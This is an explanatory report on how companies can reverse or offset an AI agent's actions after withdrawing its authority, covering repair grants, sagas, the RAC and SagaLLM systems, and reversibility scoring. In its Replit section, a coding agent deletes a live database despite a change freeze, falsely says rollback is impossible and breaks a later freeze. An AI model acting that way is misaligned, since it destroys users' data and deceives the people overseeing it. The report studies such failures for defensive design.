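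The short time allowed for cancelling a refund is another reason to use a combined command. If the shop's provider allows 30 minutes, as Stripe does, the shop has until about 12:30 to cancel. Charging the card after that is harder to justify and more likely to fail. A shop that takes two hours to approve a repair loses the chance to cancel, which is the better option.

Some repairs are possible only if somebody prepared them before the action, so it is too late to start planning them after the agent's authority is withdrawn. *Revoco* describes how to undo 91 operations, and 39 of them depend on saving the earlier state first. For instance, if an agent replaces a supplier's bank details, there may be no other record of the old account number.

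In its own benchmark, *Revoco* prevented or reversed the damage in 15 of 18 malicious scenarios and blocked nothing in 39 harmless ones. The benchmark compares the state of a simulated world before and after, so a rollback that reports success but changes nothing counts as a failure. But *Revoco*'s developer also wrote the scenarios, and the instructions for seven of the eight types of system have never run against a live one. The documentation warns that matching a tool to the wrong reversal produces a "confident, wrong rollback", which is worse than none.

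Bhatia and Neuman argue for a closer link, with the compensating action included in the capability token, the signed permission that an agent carries and passes on. When one company's agent delegates to another's, the second agent receives only the token, not the original plan. If the token doesn't include the remedy, that agent has no instructions for repairing anything. In their view, a token that carries authority to incur a cost must also carry authority for the remedy.

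Whoever issues the grant should choose the remedy at the same time, but putting the authority for it in the same token creates a problem. If withdrawing the token ends all its powers, the operator loses the remedy just when it is needed. If the remedy survives withdrawal, anyone who has stolen the token can still use it. The token could instead describe the remedy and name the service that may carry it out, without giving its holder permission to do so.

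*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has one component both decide whether an action may go ahead and invoke a rollback if another part of the system can't enforce that decision. This is reasonable when the action has changed only the company's own systems, where the component can observe the result, but it is riskier for a payment whose outcome is unknown.

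Even *Revoco*, which has one command, requires two decisions for accounts. A person has to confirm each restored account because the tool can't distinguish an accidental deletion from a deliberate one.

### One incident procedure, two decisions

A company can get most of the speed of a combined command by using a single procedure that still authorises withdrawal and compensation separately. An alarm or any employee can start the procedure. The software withdraws the agent's grant at once, looks up what happened and drafts a repair. It carries out the repair only if a separate *repair grant* covers it.

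The company writes the repair grant in advance, together with the original grant. For the shop's refund, it might look like this:

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted action | Cancel a refund that the complaints agent issued |
| Evidence required | A lookup finds the refund under the shop's own reference |
| Limit | $1,000 in total, one cancellation per refund |
| Start | When the operator withdraws the refund grant |
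| Expiry | 24 hours later |
| Not covered | Charging a card, restoring an account, paying anyone new |

The repair grant needs its own epoch number, because if it shared one with the refund grant, raising that number would end both. It must also last longer than the refund grant, which expires at 12:10:00, because a lookup may take hours.

The limit should depend on what the shop knows. Let *E* be the total of unwanted refunds that a lookup has confirmed, *R* the total of repairs that have gone through or might have, and *L* the limit in the repair grant. Then

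next repair ≤ min(*L* − *R*, *E* − *R*)

At 12:00:05, *E* is zero because nobody has confirmed the refund, so the grant permits no repair. At 12:05:00, *E* is $1,000 and the shop may recover the full amount. If the cancellation times out, *R* becomes $1,000 and the permitted amount falls to zero until somebody finds out whether the cancellation went through. Wei and Xiong treat unknown outcomes in ordinary spending the same way. The formula counts only confirmed refunds but subtracts repairs that may have happened, so uncertainty can only reduce what the shop may recover from the customer.

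The example excludes card charges because the operator can't grant a right the shop doesn't have. The customer's agreement to pay for one order doesn't normally cover a new charge a week later, and the customer could dispute it with the bank. The customer may also have been owed the refund. A person who can read the complaint needs to decide whether the refund was owed and whether the shop may make a new charge.

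Preparing repairs in advance also shows which actions can't be repaired, so the company can restrict them before anything goes wrong. In one of *Revoco*'s test scenarios, an agent tried to send six irreversible wire transfers. With detection alone, four went out before the pattern was visible. With a limit on how much irreversible work each grant allowed, two went out, and with a tighter limit, only one did.

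### Who should hold the repair grant

There is little direct evidence on whether to authorise compensation separately from withdrawal. Of the 435 works in Ding and colleagues' survey, only 27 offered a rollback mechanism, and none of those 27 scored the rollback of external effects after the agent's authority had lapsed. The comparison below is therefore based mostly on how each design works.

| Holder | What happens in the refund case | Main weakness |
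|---|---|---|
| A separate repair service | Cancels the refund just after 12:05:00, when the lookup confirms it | A fault or a stolen credential can affect many customers |
| A person | Reads the case and approves the cancellation, perhaps at 12:20; after 12:30 only a charge is left | May be asleep, or may approve without reading |
| The same agent under a new grant | Could cancel the refund just after 12:05:00 | May repeat whatever led the operator to stop it |

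A separate compensation service isn't affected by whatever went wrong inside the agent. *POLAR* (2026) describes one such system, STRATUS, in which a dedicated undo agent keeps a stack of executed actions and reverses them. The service should have its own credentials and take its facts from the provider's records, because a compromised refund agent could otherwise give it invented refunds to cancel. If the service is itself a language model, it needs the same limits as any other agent.

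A person can judge whether the customer deserved the refund, which cannot be looked up. But the approval has to cover the exact action. In February 2025, attackers altered the screen on which employees of the exchange Bybit approved transfers. According to Syed and colleagues, the employees saw what looked like a routine transfer but approved a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet, and the exchange lost more than $1.4 billion. European payment rules deal with a similar risk by tying each authentication code to one amount and one payee, so the code becomes invalid if either changes.

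*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies this idea to customer-service agents. A program outside the agent writes the confirmation request from the pending action and the current facts. The person's approval covers one execution of that action, and any change requires a new approval. Giving a reason doesn't count as approval, so a customer who answers "why do you want to cancel?" hasn't yet authorised the cancellation. For the shop, the request might read "cancel the $1,000 refund on order 4417, committed at 12:00:03".

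The person also needs enough information to decide quickly. Zhu and colleagues recommend handing over the original requests, the known effects, the possibilities still open, the remaining work and the actions the person may take. The repair program still needs its own permission, and in Zhang's Agent libOS, human approval can't make up for a missing one.

**The same agent** can carry out the compensation. It already has the details of the case, and no one has to build another program. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the operator stopped the agent. A single-use grant to cancel one refund carries little risk if the customer changed the order, but even a narrow grant is a mistake if the operator suspects that somebody has taken over the agent.

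An honest agent may still choose its repairs badly. Zhu and colleagues gave two small models 29 simulated recovery tasks each. When the models had only the evidence from the providers, they completed 9 of the 58 tasks in a way that the checker could certify as safe. When a planning program also recommended the next step, they completed 30. In both conditions, a fixed check blocked inadmissible actions before they reached the simulated services, so the models mostly failed by leaving work undone. Larger models would probably do better, but the result supports letting the agent propose a repair while ordinary code decides whether to allow it.

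The best arrangement for the shop seems to be a repair service that can cancel confirmed refunds up to a small limit, with a person deciding everything else. Wei and Xiong similarly let standing permission cover changes that somebody can offset, but they require fresh human approval for irreversible ones, with different people requesting and approving the action. The shop's service would cancel the $1,000 refund shortly after 12:05:00. If the provider refused, the service would stop and send the case to a person, who would decide whether to ask the customer for the money.

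## Carrying out compensation and recording what it cannot repair

The shop has only one refund to offset, but an agent that books a trip may have paid an airline, two hotels and a railway before anyone withdraws its authority. Somebody then has to work out which bookings to cancel, in what order and at what cost. Sagas, a database technique from the 1980s, dealt with a similar problem in jobs that ran long enough to hold up other work.

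Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, split such a job into a sequence of shorter transactions and let other users' transactions run in between. Either every transaction in the sequence completes, or the database runs compensating transactions to amend the part that did. In the usual notation, the steps T1 to Tn have compensations C1 to Cn. If T4 fails after three steps have committed, the full history is

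T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The compensations run in the reverse order of the original steps because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, if a hotel booking came with an airport pickup, the software should cancel the pickup before the room.

Compensation produces a state the business can accept, which usually differs from the state before the agent acted. Each step becomes visible as soon as it commits, so other people can act on it before its compensation runs. While an agent holds a hotel's last room, for example, another guest may see "sold out" and go elsewhere. Cancelling the booking puts the room back on sale, but the hotel has still lost that guest.

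The notation includes no C4 because a failed database transaction leaves nothing to undo. An agent's T4 is a request to another company, which may have taken effect even if it times out. Restate, a workflow software company, allows for this in its example travel agent program, which registers each cancellation before it sends the booking. If a booking fails, the rollback tries to cancel that booking too.

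### Steps with no way back

Some steps have no useful compensation, so designers of sagas also plan for a *pivot*, the step after which the job can only go forward. Later steps should be *retriable*, meaning that software can repeat them until they succeed.

| Kind of step | Example from a trip | What to do if a step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compensable | Booking a room with free cancellation | Cancel it and the steps before it |
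| Pivot | Buying a ticket that nobody can refund | If the purchase fails, cancel the earlier steps; if it succeeds, finish the trip |
| Retriable | Sending the traveller the itinerary | Send it again |

The pivot, the step after which a task must be completed rather than undone, should come as late as possible, after every step that might fail permanently. Withdrawing an agent's authority complicates this because the agent also needs permission to finish the task. If its authority is withdrawn after it cancels an old ticket but before it buys the new one, it can't complete the exchange.

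### Cancelling a trip for $210

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) describes a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with five bookings and a budget of $5,000. The prices and terms below are invented. The traveller's company cancels the trip and withdraws the agent's grant just before the agent books the flight home.

| Step | Booking | Paid | Cancellation terms | Refund | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
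| T1 | Flight to Berlin | $900 | $150 fee | $750 | $150 |
| T2 | Berlin hotel, four nights | $640 | Free until the day before arrival | $640 | $0 |
| T3 | Train to Cologne | $60 | Non-refundable | $0 | $60 |
| T4 | Cologne hotel, two nights | $300 | Free until 18:00 today, then one night's price | $300 | $0 |
| Total | | $1,900 | | $1,690 | $210 |

If the agent had left the train ticket until last, the company would have lost only $150.

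The same procedure applies to each booking:

1. **Confirm the effect.** The repair service looks up the booking with the company that holds it. If the Cologne hotel never received the request, there may be nothing to cancel.
2. **Check the repair window.** After 18:00, cancelling the Cologne hotel costs $150, and the total loss rises to $360.
3. **Choose the compensation.** The airline might offer a $900 voucher instead of $750 in cash, which is better only if the company will use it. Another employee may be able to take the train.
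4. **Obtain the grant.** The repair needs its own permission, as the shop's cancellation did.
5. **Send it with its own idempotency key.** Both the key and the booking reference should stay the same if the service has to repeat the cancellation.
6. **Record what remains.** Here the entry might read "$1,690 due back, $750 of it not yet received; $210 lost; airline and hotels still hold the traveller's details".

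Reverse order matters only for steps that depend on each other. If the airline's fee were due to double in ten minutes, the service could cancel the flight first, because the hotels would honour their bookings either way.

Cancelling everything may also be the wrong choice. If the Cologne hotel were the only problem, the traveller would probably rather change hotels than lose $210 and the trip.

### When a compensation comes early, runs twice or fails

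Suppose the agent's booking request to the Berlin hotel gets stuck in a queue:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | The agent sends the booking. |
| 12:00:05 | The repair service sends a cancellation. The hotel finds no booking and replies that there is nothing to cancel. |
| 12:00:20 | The booking commits, and the hotel charges $640. |

The company now has a live booking that its records show as cancelled. Restate advises developers to write compensations that safely handle a booking that no longer exists. That is good advice for repeated cancellations, but a booking may also be missing because it hasn't been made yet. The repair service should keep the case open until it has proof that the original request has ended. Or the hotel could record the cancelled reference and refuse any later booking that uses it.

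Running a compensation twice is harmless if it only cancels a room, but a repeated repayment of $640 costs the company another $640.

The repair must use a different key from the booking, or the provider may treat the repair as a repeat of the booking. If the agent's framework and a separate repair service can both start the same repair, they need to use the same key for it.

A compensation can also fail outright, for example if the Cologne hotel's system is down. In the pseudocode for *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, a failed compensation ends the rollback with an error report. If the cancellations run in reverse order, that failure would leave the Berlin hotel and the flight booked, with $1,390 still to recover. Restate's example waits for each cancellation before starting the next, so one that keeps failing delays the others. For independent bookings, it seems better to continue with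 the other cancellations and pass the failed one to a person while there is still time before 18:00.

There is little evidence on how agents handle a fault during compensation. Sah and colleagues list it as one of five points at which an agent's action can break, but their experiments don't test it and cover three of the other four.

### Robust Agent Compensation

*Robust Agent Compensation*, which Srinath Perera and colleagues presented in May 2026, moves rollback out of the model and into ordinary code. A developer can add RAC to an existing agent without rewriting it. It works as follows:

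1. RAC writes each tool call to a durable log before the call runs, then adds the result or the error.
2. After an error that looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
3. If that fails, it asks a language model for an alternative tool and tries that.
4. If that fails too, it reads the completed calls from the log, reverses their order and runs the compensation for each.
5. It adds a report of what happened to the agent's context, so the model can decide what to do next.

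To cancel a flight, RAC needs the information that "cancel flight" reverses "book flight" and that the cancellation uses the confirmation number returned by the booking. A developer can supply such pairs in the agent's settings or in the tool's description under the Model Context Protocol. Otherwise, a language model guesses them, as it did in most of RAC's tests.

The pseudocode contains neither a lookup nor an idempotency key, so if a hotel booked the room but its reply got lost, RAC's retry could book a second one. The first room could stay booked, because RAC marks a call that returned an error as failed and rolls back only completed calls.

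Perera and colleagues tested RAC against SagaLLM and a plain agent built in LangGraph on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. All three systems used Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Tasks | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% |

An agent could succeed here by declining a task without leaving side effects, and the systems other than RAC mostly did that in telecom. RAC fully completed 99% of the telecom tasks, while SagaLLM completed 2% and the plain agent 1%. On these tasks, RAC took 58 seconds and used 176,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes), compared with 32 seconds and 100,000 tokens for SagaLLM.

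REALM-Bench has harder planning problems. On five whose descriptions mention the possible failures, almost every run succeeded, so the main difference was in the time, tokens and compensations each system used. On one problem, SagaLLM took 646 seconds and 250,000 tokens, while RAC took 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens. On another, SagaLLM carried out 137 compensations, while the results list none for RAC. With real bookings, each unnecessary cancellation could incur a fee.

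In the most relevant test, which Perera and colleagues added, an agent books flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent has to cancel the first two.

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Plain agent with recovery instructions | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but no system passed reliably, and the stronger model didn't help. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucination. The results also list 15 compensations for RAC with Gemini, although a run needs only two. Handwritten pairs might have done better. Perera and colleagues tried them on other problems but report no result for this one.

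The comparison is also weaker because Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code themselves, after it didn't run and its authors didn't reply. Another weakness is that they report conflicting results for RAC on the same problem with the same model, with three successes out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

If only the Cologne hotel booking failed and RAC found no alternative, it would also cancel the flight, because it rolls back every completed call. Perera and colleagues leave partial rollback to future work.

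### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues call this a simplification and defend it with the example of printing text to a screen. There is no "unprint" command, and an error after every printed line would make the system unusable.

Sending an e-mail has no reverse command either. If the trip agent sends the traveller's passport number to the wrong address and a later booking fails, RAC will cancel the other bookings and skip the e-mail. The rollback then looks complete, although the worst effect, the disclosure of the passport number, remains.

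By contrast, the software in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) treats an unknown tool as irreversible until someone classifies it.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
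| R3 | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can undo or offset the effect | Never act alone |

By this scheme, the flight to Berlin is R2 and the e-mail is R4. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 tool servers. They labelled 333 as having no outside effect, 115 as irreversible and only 18 as compensable. RAC's assumption would treat all 448 tools in the first two groups as harmless, although the irreversible ones, about a quarter of them, are dangerous.

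These labels are drafts and may understate the problem. When Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher.

A company can mark its harmless tools once and have the rollback report list any other tool that has no compensation as "not repaired". This avoids both an error for every printed line and a false report of success.

### SagaLLM and the missing trigger

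SagaLLM relies more on the model. It plans the whole job first, pairs each operation with a compensation and records which steps depend on which. According to Perera and colleagues, it prompts the model to write the code, find the compensations and fill in their inputs. Separate agents, each given a small amount of context, then check the plan for mistakes.

One of Chang and Geng's tests gives good reason to check a model's plans. Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a family's Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. But rolling back in that test meant changing a timetable, so it doesn't show whether SagaLLM can recover money from a hotel.

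Planning can also cause unnecessary compensations. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on one problem that had no solution, SagaLLM replanned for ten rounds and carried out about 34,000 of them before it stopped.

Withdrawing authority does not itself trigger compensation in either system. RAC starts compensation after an error or a timeout, and SagaLLM does so after a failed operation or a failed check. In the cancelled trip, all four bookings succeeded, so if the operator withdraws the grant and the agent makes no further call, neither system starts compensation and the company keeps paying for the rooms.

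If the agent tries to book the flight home, a fence rejects the request, and RAC may treat the rejection as an ordinary error. Following its published steps, RAC could then query a model for another way to buy the ticket, even though the operator does not want it bought. If that also failed, RAC would start cancelling bookings. Those cancellations would fail too if its cancellation tools used the agent's withdrawn credentials.

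None of the tests covered this case. A sensible design would give "grant withdrawn" its own error code, so that the system skips the retries and the search for alternatives and passes the log to the separately authorised repair service.

### Restoring Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion.

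The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". Fortune describes the recovery as manual, but the data was recovered in both accounts. An operator should therefore check what the backup system holds rather than rely on the agent that caused the damage.

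Bringing the records back was *restoration*, because it returned the data to an earlier state. Replit also offered compensation. NDTV reports that Masad promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". A refund offsets some of the harm but doesn't bring back any records. Restoring the database also did not give Lemkin back the time spent on the incident.

Restoration can cause further damage. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, a rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits. If a colleague had added 50 new customers after the deletion, a full rollback would have removed them.

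Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files and databases. In the file tests, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all four test files, while merging the versions removed only the agent's edit. In a code repository, a command to undo the latest change removed a colleague's later contribution and left the agent's in place. The tests were small and deliberately chosen, but they show why a restored database that matches its old copy may still be missing work that others added later.

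A backup also restores only the system it came from. If the agent had e-mailed all 1,200 executives before deleting their records, restoring the database would have left those messages in their inboxes.

The restoration didn't stop the agent either. The Register reports that on 20 July Lemkin tried again to freeze changes, and the agent broke the freeze within seconds. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Masad announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones. This would limit what a later mistake could affect, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

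### What no later action can repair

Some harm can't be repaired. Disclosed information stays known, and paying for an injured person's treatment doesn't undo the injury. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how agents can revise work in progress, treats time as unrecoverable and leaves it out of the state that a rollback restores. That is reasonable for software, but a new ticket can't replace a wedding that a traveller missed because of a wrong booking.

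For such effects, most of the protection has to come before the action.

Approval beforehand is the simplest safeguard, but people can handle only a limited number of requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and counted 1,904 points at which the software would have asked a person for approval. Only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have needed no approval. That many requests are likely to cause consent fatigue, which is another reason to save fresh approval for irreversible actions.

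Software can also check whether an action can be undone before it lets the agent act. *POLAR* scores each action's reversibility from 0 to 1, deducts a share for losses such as a cancellation fee, and blocks anything below 0.80. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step blocks the whole sequence. With POLAR, average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task type. In the worst case, a retail agent's task score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, but they show that blocking every action that can't be adequately undone can stop useful work.

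**Delayed execution**, as with an "undo send" button, leaves time to cancel an action, and a company can use its own records to decide how long the delay should be. If its staff catch 80% of misdirected messages within ten minutes, holding each message for ten minutes should let them stop about 80% of them. A delay suits an invoice better than an urgent warning to a patient, because a late warning may cause harm.

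Notifying the people affected can limit harm that has already begun. For example, a customer who hears about a wrong charge can avoid an overdraft. The notice should describe what happened, what the company has repaired and what the person can still do.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must usually tell the people affected as well. Accidental destruction of personal data also counts as a breach, so restoring a deleted database doesn't automatically end the duty to report the deletion.

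**Liability** determines who bears the remaining losses. It depends on the country, the contract and the kind of harm, but a company shouldn't expect to escape a claim by blaming its agent. Air Canada tried this with its chatbot and failed. If the agent cancelled the trip by mistake, a $1,690 refund doesn't settle who pays the other $210, and a traveller stranded in Berlin may also have a claim for meals and a hotel. The company should keep its record of the original effect after paying the refund, because the traveller, an insurer or a court may need to know what the refund did not cover.
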